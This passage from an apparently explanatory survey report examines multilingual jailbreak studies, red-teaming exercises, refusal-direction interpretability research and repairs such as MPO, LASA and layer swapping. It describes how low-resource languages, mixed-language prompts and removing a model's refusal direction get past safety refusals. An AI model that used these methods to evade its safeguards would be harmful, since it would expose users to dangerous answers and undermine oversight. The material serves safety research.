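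Between October 2025 and January 2026, they sent all versions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers in that language for harm from 1 to 5, which produced 52,272 ratings. The success rates below are the share of ratings above 1, so they include answers that a rater found only mildly harmful.

| Model | English | Spanish |
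|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

Pixtral was the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen was the most vulnerable in Spanish. This change in ranking is the study's strongest result. Different people rated the two languages, so a more lenient Spanish-speaking panel could explain the lower overall rate in Spanish. But leniency would not easily explain why Pixtral's rate fell by 18.5 points while Qwen's rose by 4.4, unless the panel was lenient only about the kinds of answer Pixtral tends to give.

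Ford and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that attacks relying on language are less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks relying on harmful images are more effective. They infer that the two kinds of attack exploit separate weaknesses in the models. However, the figures behind this are relative to a reference attack that adds noise or distractions to the prompt. Role-play had about 3.2 times the odds of success of the noise attack in English and 1.5 times in Spanish. The odds ratio of 0.45 they report for role-play in Spanish compared with English is the ratio of these two figures.

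The reported gain for harmful images is also a relative one, measured against text embedded in an image. Prompts with images succeeded less often overall in Spanish than in English (22.6% against 26.7%), as did text-only prompts (23.1% against 28.8%). The study therefore shows that the relative strength of attacks changes with the language, but not that image attacks become more dangerous in Spanish.

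The claim that three of the four model families had become safer since the previous generation has a similar problem, because it is based on comparing older results in English with newer results averaged over both languages. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1%, only slightly below the 19.2% of its predecessor, GPT-4o. Pixtral and Qwen did improve in English, by 12 and 7 percentage points.

The scenario mattered more than the model in the statistical analysis. In the item response study and the search trials, too, the content of the request was the best predictor of whether an attack would work.

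### A joint exercise by government institutes

Government bodies can recruit native speakers in many countries at once. In the largest official exercise on multilingual safeguards in this report, institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without identifying which model was which.

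The exercise covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, though some languages were tested with only part of it. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. A language model classified every answer, and people then reviewed its classifications and overrode those they disagreed with.

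On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most non-English results were slightly worse than the English ones, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of them. These rates can't be converted directly into attack success rates, because some prompts were harmless and an acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe.

Both models were weakest on jailbreaking, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers in this category were acceptable. The category also includes attempts to make a model reveal a password or ignore earlier instructions, so it is broader than jailbreaking as described so far. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the acceptability rate in English was about 8% below the rate in the best other language for one model and 14% below it for the other.

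The exercise also included an unusually broad comparison of an automated judge with people. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in six languages: Korean (6.7%), French (8.3%), Farsi (8.9%), Mandarin (10.6%), Telugu (15.0%) and Japanese (18.9%).

Kiswahili is not among the six, although it has far less training text than Japanese. A judge's reliability evidently can't be predicted from the amount of training text alone. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning, so its verdicts made the models look safer than they were.

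People caught some problems that no judge could have resolved from the text. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. Machine translation into Cantonese also often drifted into Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

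Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. The main results come from one run per language and, in most languages, a few annotators. Some tests were repeated in English, Mandarin and Japanese. The same international network later ran a joint exercise on AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Its report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), includes separate analyses for eight languages other than English.

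### Singapore's red-teaming challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has also organised competitions in which people write the prompts. The first, in late 2024, brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. Acting as ordinary users, they tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists 1,335 successful attempts, 86.1% of which took a single message. Questions that invited flattering stereotypes, such as which province has the prettiest people, worked especially well.

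Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes. This share doesn't account for how many attempts participants made in each language, so it is not an attack success rate. Participants may also have been better at finding stereotypes in their own language, as IMDA partly acknowledges. The models were supposed to avoid bias in ordinary conversation, so the result is little evidence of whether they refuse harmful requests.

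Human judgments needed checking here too, because trained annotators rejected about 40% of the 2,209 answers that participants submitted as biased. The annotators rejected nearly the same share of the 3,104 answers submitted in a later online round.

In the second challenge, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract secret data from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports initial observations, and IMDA plans to publish a full report later in 2026. One participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to get the data in English, but a single simple question in Khmer worked at once. This example involves only one person and one app. Part of the gap could be luck, because the same prompt sometimes worked on one attempt and failed on another. Experience could also explain some of it if the participant tried English first.

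### What developers publish

Developers can test their own models in more detail than outsiders can, but only five of the 24 technical reports in the 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues described testing in several languages. Developers have released many models since, so the proportion may have changed. A report that mentions multilingual testing may still not give refusal rates by language, which readers would need to identify the languages in which a model is weak.

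*RedVox* (2026) searched speech-model developers' technical reports and model cards for eight terms, including "red teaming", "toxicity" and "jailbreak". This search can show whether a developer discusses safety, but not how the model behaves in Italian or German. The paper's own tests used native speakers of German, Spanish, French and Italian. For English, 13 of the 18 participants were not native speakers, so even the usual reference language can have the least natural input.

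The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up to work on safety, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in July 2026. This brief on testing for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks states that safety training is rare outside English and, where it happens, covers a handful of high-resource languages. Meta, by contrast, says it collects safety data for every language it supports.

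The brief recommends that native speakers write the attacks and that developers validate automated judges separately in each language. It also recommends reporting results by language, type of harm, method of attack and disagreement between raters, instead of as one overall score. It contains no such results for the members' own models.

The Frontier Model Forum also advises testing the model separately from the finished product, which may include guardrail classifiers. If a product answers a harmful request in Telugu, the model's refusals may have failed, the classifier may have missed the request, or both, and the fix depends on which happened. Most of the academic tests described so far reached commercial models through a developer's interface, where outsiders often can't distinguish the model's failures from the classifier's.

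Under the brief, answers on the most dangerous subjects should be judged by how much they help someone beyond what that person could already find, which is a higher standard than whether they break the rules. In a language with little technical material online, an answer that only repeats English textbooks could help substantially. Measuring this requires comparing the answer with what people can find by searching the web in the same language.

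Such tests need people who know both the language and the technical subject, and few people do. Each translator or annotation service that handles the prompts could also leak dangerous details, and export controls may limit who can see the material. The Frontier Model Forum therefore favours publishing methods and overall results while keeping sensitive prompts private. Refusal rates by language could be published under this approach because they reveal none of the prompts, but attackers could use them to choose which languages to try first.

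## Studies of model internals and of repairs

Refusal rates by language show where a model is weak, but not why. When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, its internal state may carry no sign that the request is harmful, or the sign may be there without leading to a refusal. The answer looks the same either way. To repair the first problem, the model needs to learn more about the language, while the second may need only a small adjustment.

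Telling these cases apart requires access to a model's internals, so the studies use open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

### The refusal direction

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in the space of these numbers largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, records the activations at one layer near the end of each request, and subtracts one average from the other:

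r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction v of length 1. For a new request with activation h, the projection onto that direction is a single score:

s = h · v

The researcher can then remove the direction from the activation, or add more of it with strength λ:

removal: h′ = h − (h · v) v

addition: h′ = h + λv

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a mean of (4, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation (2, 3) has a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Removing the direction subtracts 3.6 × v from the activation and leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which has a score of zero.

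When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, chat models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, later found separate directions for different kinds of refusal, although adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

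Removal and addition are interventions, which test whether an activation affects what the model does. Probing only reads the activations. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a request is harmful. If the probe works on new requests, the activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use that information.

### A shared direction with uneven refusals

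In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction is the same across 14 languages. Removing the direction found in English made models comply with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% on three models. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, and removing the English direction raised the rate to 87%.

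The refusal mechanism therefore seems to be largely shared between languages, but unmodified models use it less consistently in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to overlap between activations on harmful and harmless requests, which is common outside English and weakens the signal to refuse.

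Before calculating the refusal direction for each language, the researchers dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. The shared direction therefore describes successful refusals and explains less about the harmful requests that the model answers.

### Overlapping scores or shifted scores

Aziz and colleagues dispute the overlap explanation. They argue that harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages usually produce distinguishable activations, but that all the scores are lower, so harmful requests don't reach the level at which the model refuses.

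An invented example shows how different these two faults are. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| | English | Shifted language | Overlapping language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful requests | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 31% | 31% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | under 0.1% | 10% |
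| Chance that a harmful request outscores a harmless one | 99.8% | 98% | 71% |
| Harmful requests refused if the threshold is 0 | over 99.9% | 93% | 93% |
| Harmless requests refused if the threshold is 0 | 50% | 7% | 76% |

The model refuses 31% of harmful requests in each of the two weaker languages. Lowering the threshold to 0 fixes this in the shifted language with few added refusals of harmless requests. In the overlapping language, it makes the model refuse most harmless requests too.

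Aziz and colleagues looked for this difference in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated a direction from ten pooled high-resource languages and used it to score requests in other languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Harmful requests had lower average scores in the low-resource languages, and on Qwen more of the direction had to be added in those languages before refusals peaked.

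Adding the direction to every request can't settle the dispute, because it can also make a model refuse harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore built a gate, a small classifier that reads the activations and decides what to do. If it labels a request harmful, the software adds the direction, and otherwise it removes it. They trained the gate on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. The averages over the six low-resource languages were:

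| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after | Remaining failures that the gate had labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 49.7% |

Refusals of harmful requests rose much more than refusals of harmless ones, as the shifted-score account predicts. General knowledge scores in four of the languages hardly changed. On Llama, a gate without the extra examples did worse than no gate, which suggests that the threshold from high-resource languages didn't suit other languages.

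The last column shows that the cause of the remaining failures differs between models. Nearly all of Gemma's were harmful requests that the gate missed. Most of Qwen's were requests that the gate identified correctly but the model answered even with the direction added. In Amharic, the gate labelled 83.6% of harmful requests correctly, yet Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests.

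The paper's title calls low-resource failures "action failures, not representation failures", which is a stronger claim than these results support. The abstract claims only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

Another problem is that the harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so a direction could separate them by topic or style alone. The harmful requests came from lists such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from a general collection of instructions.

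The refusal rates are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested the same three models with 572 translated requests per language, and Aziz and colleagues built on the same dataset. In Yoruba, Wang and colleagues report that Qwen complied with 74.0% of harmful requests, while Aziz and colleagues report that it refused 43.5%. These figures add up to more than 100%, and so do those for Gemma and Llama. The two teams used different judges. Aziz and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand and found that 32 of the 146 their judge had called refusals were not. The score comparisons don't depend on the judge, so this error doesn't affect them.

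### Matched requests in Minionese

*Minionese* pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless version that changes only the harmful phrase, which removes much of the difference in topic and style between the two. It covers three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B) and 18 languages in four groups, from English and Spanish down to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese.

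With fully translated requests, Llama's average attack success rate was about 8% in the highest-resource group, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Every answer that was not a refusal counted as a success. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests well in the three highest-resource groups, with a ranking score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' scores fell close to chance in the later layers of all three models.

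These results suggest that attacks succeed for different reasons in different languages. In the third group (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the probes usually worked even where attacks often succeeded, so the activations contained information about harm that did not produce a refusal. The paper calls this "subthreshold activation". In the lowest-resource languages, the information itself was weak.

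The classification of failures by layer gives less support to the view that models recognise harm and only fail to refuse. Most cases were "mixed", with both the representation of harm and the signal to refuse weakened. The analysis found no case in which harm was fully represented and only the refusal was missing. Swahili is also hard to classify. Attacks in Swahili succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen, but harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated than in the other languages in its group.

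Aziz and colleagues found usable information about harm in Yoruba, while *Minionese* found little in the later layers. The matched requests may explain part of this, because a probe can't rely on a general difference in topic. The layers may explain the rest, since Aziz and colleagues took their scores at layers 10 to 20, where removing the direction had the greatest effect, while the probes in *Minionese* failed mainly near the output.

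*Minionese* also measures the angle between the activation directions that distinguish harm in English and in other languages. An angle of 0° means the two directions line up, and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angles were 40° to 65° even for high-resource languages, and 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource group. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, possibly because *Minionese* compares the weights of trained probes instead of differences between average activations. With 770 requests per language and several thousand numbers in each activation, many different probes would fit equally well, so some of the angle may be noise.

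The benchmark includes English requests in which only the harmful phrase is translated. These requests succeeded against Llama 82% of the time when the phrase was in Yoruba and 85% when it was in Zulu. The paper suggests that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language, but its main probe and angle measurements used fully translated requests. A simpler possibility is that the model couldn't interpret the one phrase that made the request harmful.

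### What would decide between the two accounts

A decisive test would start with matched pairs like those in *Minionese*, but written or corrected by native speakers. For each language, the tester would keep only the harmful requests that the model refuses in English but answers in translation, and whose translation it can paraphrase correctly. The paraphrase condition excludes requests that the model can't understand.

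The tester would then add the refusal direction to both requests in each pair, in equal and gradually increasing amounts, without a gate. If the scores are only shifted, some amount should make the model refuse the harmful request while still answering the harmless one. If the scores overlap, any amount large enough to restore refusals would also block many of the harmless requests. Adding a direction unrelated to harm at the same strength would show whether the refusals came from general disruption.

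The answer could well differ by language and model. Meanwhile, repairs provide indirect evidence, because each relies on an assumption about what is missing.

### MPO: matching the preference for safe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. For a request with one answer of each kind, the reward gap is

gap = (average log-probability per token of the safe answer) − (average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer)

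On Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap in log-probability per token between the safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Each token of the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times as probable, on average, as a token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The attack success rate was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

MPO trains the model to close this difference by minimising

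(β × gap in the target language − original gap in English)² + (change in the model's English activations)²

where β is a scaling factor. The first term raises the preference for safe answers in the target language towards its level in English, and the second protects the model's behaviour in English. The training data consisted of 100 pairs of safe and unsafe answers in English, machine-translated into six languages. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained other copies on the same data with existing methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO). The MultiJail results were:

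| Language | Llama before | Llama after DPO | Llama after MPO | Gemma 2 before | Gemma 2 after MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 7.9% |

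A hundred examples seem too few to teach a model to recognize harm in Swahili from scratch, so the drop on Llama suggests that the model could already recognize much of it. The evidence is weak, though, because DPO training on the same data barely changed the Swahili rate. The scoring also counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so some of the drop may come from irrelevant answers turning into refusals.

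Usefulness was largely preserved. Llama's average mathematics score in the six languages rose from 40.1 to 44.7, while its general knowledge score fell slightly, from 45.4 to 44.7. Neither test measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### LASA: reading harm at a language-neutral layer

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, tested whether safety learned in a few languages can reach others without any safety training in them. The method has three steps:

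1. Find the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning instead of by language. It was the 14th of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and the 19th of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B.
2. Train a small classifier at that layer to label requests as harmful or harmless, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
3. Train the model to use the classifier's verdict. When the classifier flags a request, the software gives the model a written note that the request is harmful and that it should refuse in the user's language.

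Yang and colleagues used only English, Chinese and Korean for the safety training and tested ten languages. They trained MPO on the same three languages, which gives it a harder test than its own paper did. The attack success rates in two of the seven unseen languages were:

| Model and requests | Swahili: before / MPO / LASA | Bengali: before / MPO / LASA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 46% / 28% / 8% | 39% / 14% / 5% |
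| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 58% / 31% / 16% | 65% / 19% / 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiJail | 56% / 46% / 13% | 27% / 16% / 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 86% / 72% / 25% | 52% / 32% / 16% |

LASA's clearest advantage is in Swahili. On the Bengali HarmBench requests, ORPO, a simpler training method, did slightly better than LASA on both models (15% on Llama and 14% on Qwen). A human check found that the judge classified only 80% of Swahili answers correctly, so the exact Swahili rates are doubtful, though that error rate is unlikely to explain a fall from 56% to 13%.

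The most useful result for the diagnosis is that the classifier's safety benefit shrank as Yang and colleagues moved it towards the input or the output. With the classifier at the final layer, the average attack success rate on Llama was 8.0%, compared with 4.4% for KTO, the best of the other training methods on that model. Information about harm in unseen languages therefore seems easiest to use in the middle of the model. This fits the scores that Aziz and colleagues took at middle layers and the failure of the probes near the output in *Minionese*.

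Recognition still depends on language ability. Across Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier was more accurate on Swahili requests when the model had a higher general knowledge score in Swahili, though the gains levelled off at higher scores. Very weak models may therefore lack the information that LASA needs.

Llama's general ability hardly changed. Qwen improved in multilingual general knowledge, but its score in multilingual mathematics fell from 61.1 to 59.4. This is the result if two column headings in the paper's table are swapped, as the score ranges suggest. As with MPO, these tests don't cover refusals of harmless requests, which a classifier could easily increase through false alarms.

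Yang and colleagues also tested requests written partly in emojis. When the emojis closely matched the original words, LASA reduced Llama's attack success rate from 29% to 3%. When the model had to infer the meaning, LASA reduced the rate from 33% to 11%, while ORPO reduced it to 4%. An attacker can therefore weaken LASA's main advantage by hiding the harmful meaning.

### Layer swapping: combining two trained copies

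*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* describes a way to make a model safer in a language without writing safety data in that language. The researchers train one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in the target language. They then measure how much each layer of each copy changed from the original model. To build the combined model, they take each layer from the copy in which it accounts for a clearly larger share of the total change. If the shares are close, they average the two versions. A finer variant makes this choice separately for two parts of each layer.

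Two safety classifiers judged the answers to MultiJail requests. Each cell gives the share judged unsafe by Gemma, followed by the share judged unsafe by Qwen Guard:

| Model and language | Original | Language copy | English safety copy | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 37.8% / 36.1% | 57.9% / 54.8% | 11.8% / 12.4% | 12.8% / 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 42.8% / 36.6% | 50.0% / 36.9% | 20.0% / 16.6% | 31.2% / 24.8% |
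| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 55.9% / 14.7% | 58.5% / 17.8% | 33.4% / 10.3% | 48.8% / 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 47.4% / 42.8% | 49.3% / 41.8% | 31.5% / 24.9% | 32.6% / 24.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, Korean | 10.7% / 11.0% | 44.6% / 40.1% | 6.6% / 6.4% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B, Bengali | 32.0% / 17.0% | 36.8% / 20.1% | 31.5% / 14.4% | 26.3% / 15.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B, Swahili | 72.9% / 27.2% | 73.4% / 27.9% | 75.8% / 31.4% | 74.3% / 29.9% |
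| Qwen 3 8B, Telugu | 50.0% / 33.5% | 52.8% / 41.2% | 51.2% / 34.3% | 45.5% / 33.7% |

Combining layers undid most of the damage from the Korean training, but on Llama the English safety copy alone was safer on average. The combined model is supposed to have better language ability. On Llama, it averaged 56.2 in reading comprehension, against 54.2 for the safety copy, and scored 50.2 in mathematics, against 48.7. These gains are small compared with the loss of about seven points of safety, as scored by the Gemma judge. The scores don't show whether the two models differ in how often they refuse harmless requests.

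Training Llama on English safety examples alone reduced unsafe answers in all four languages, so the model must have been able to apply some of what it learned about refusing in English to other languages. The same training did not help Qwen 3 in Swahili. This could mean that the model didn't detect the harm, or that English training didn't connect the harm to a refusal. The second explanation is plausible because LASA worked in Swahili on the earlier Qwen 2.5, but the two models differ.

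The two judges' ratings differ most for Swahili. Gemma marked 55.9% of the original Llama's Swahili answers as unsafe, and Qwen Guard marked 14.7%. The layer-swapping results therefore do not reliably measure the size of any effect in that language.

### Unseen languages, mixed languages and renewed search

The three repairs faced tests of different difficulty:

| Repair | Languages with safety training | Languages tested without it | Mixed-language test |
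|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | English and six others | None in its own main results | CSRT |
| LASA | English, Chinese and Korean | Seven | None in its main results |
| Layer swapping | English | Four | None in its main results |

On the CSRT requests, which mix languages within a sentence, MPO reduced the attack success rate from 18.1% to 1.6% on Llama and from 4.8% to 1.9% on Gemma. This is encouraging because the training data contained no mixed sentences, although it covered most of the languages in the CSRT requests.

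All the main safety results come from fixed lists of requests. These can show that a repair stops known attacks, but a search that adapts to the repaired model might find others. After LASA, 8% of Swahili requests still succeeded on Llama, and more might succeed with repeated attempts.

A better test would run the same automated search before and after the repair, with the same query budget, and count the distinct requests and languages that produce failures. It should also send matched harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything in Swahili would pass any search for harmful answers.

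### How long safety lasts under further training

Developers and users often fine-tune open models for their own languages, which can undo a repair. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a preliminary report, a volunteer research team fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, on harmful examples, then tested it with harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. The team based the requests on recent news so that the model was less likely to have seen them before, and native or near-native speakers checked the requests.

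Safety declined after training on as few as 50 harmful examples. The decline was sharp with one training setting and much smaller with another, so testing only one setting could be misleading about how fragile the model is. The report gives no matching results for requests in a single language, so it can't show whether safety declines faster for mixed-language requests than for English ones.

Many answers were "confused", meaning that the model replied in the wrong language, treated the request as a translation exercise or wrote something incoherent. These answers, which were neither refusals nor harmful, made up about 30% of the total before any fine-tuning and 44% to 45% in the models fine-tuned in English. Counting every answer that wasn't harmful as safe would have given the original model a safety score of 96%, although it refused only 66% of the requests. Some of the confused answers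 could become harmful if a later version understands mixed sentences better.

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training data is harmless. In the layer-swapping study, training on ordinary Korean instructions raised the share of unsafe answers in Korean from 37.8% to 57.9% on Llama and from 10.7% to 44.6% on Qwen, as scored by the Gemma judge. Mixing the English safety examples into the Korean training data returned the rates to about their original levels, at 37.1% on Llama and 11.4% on Qwen.
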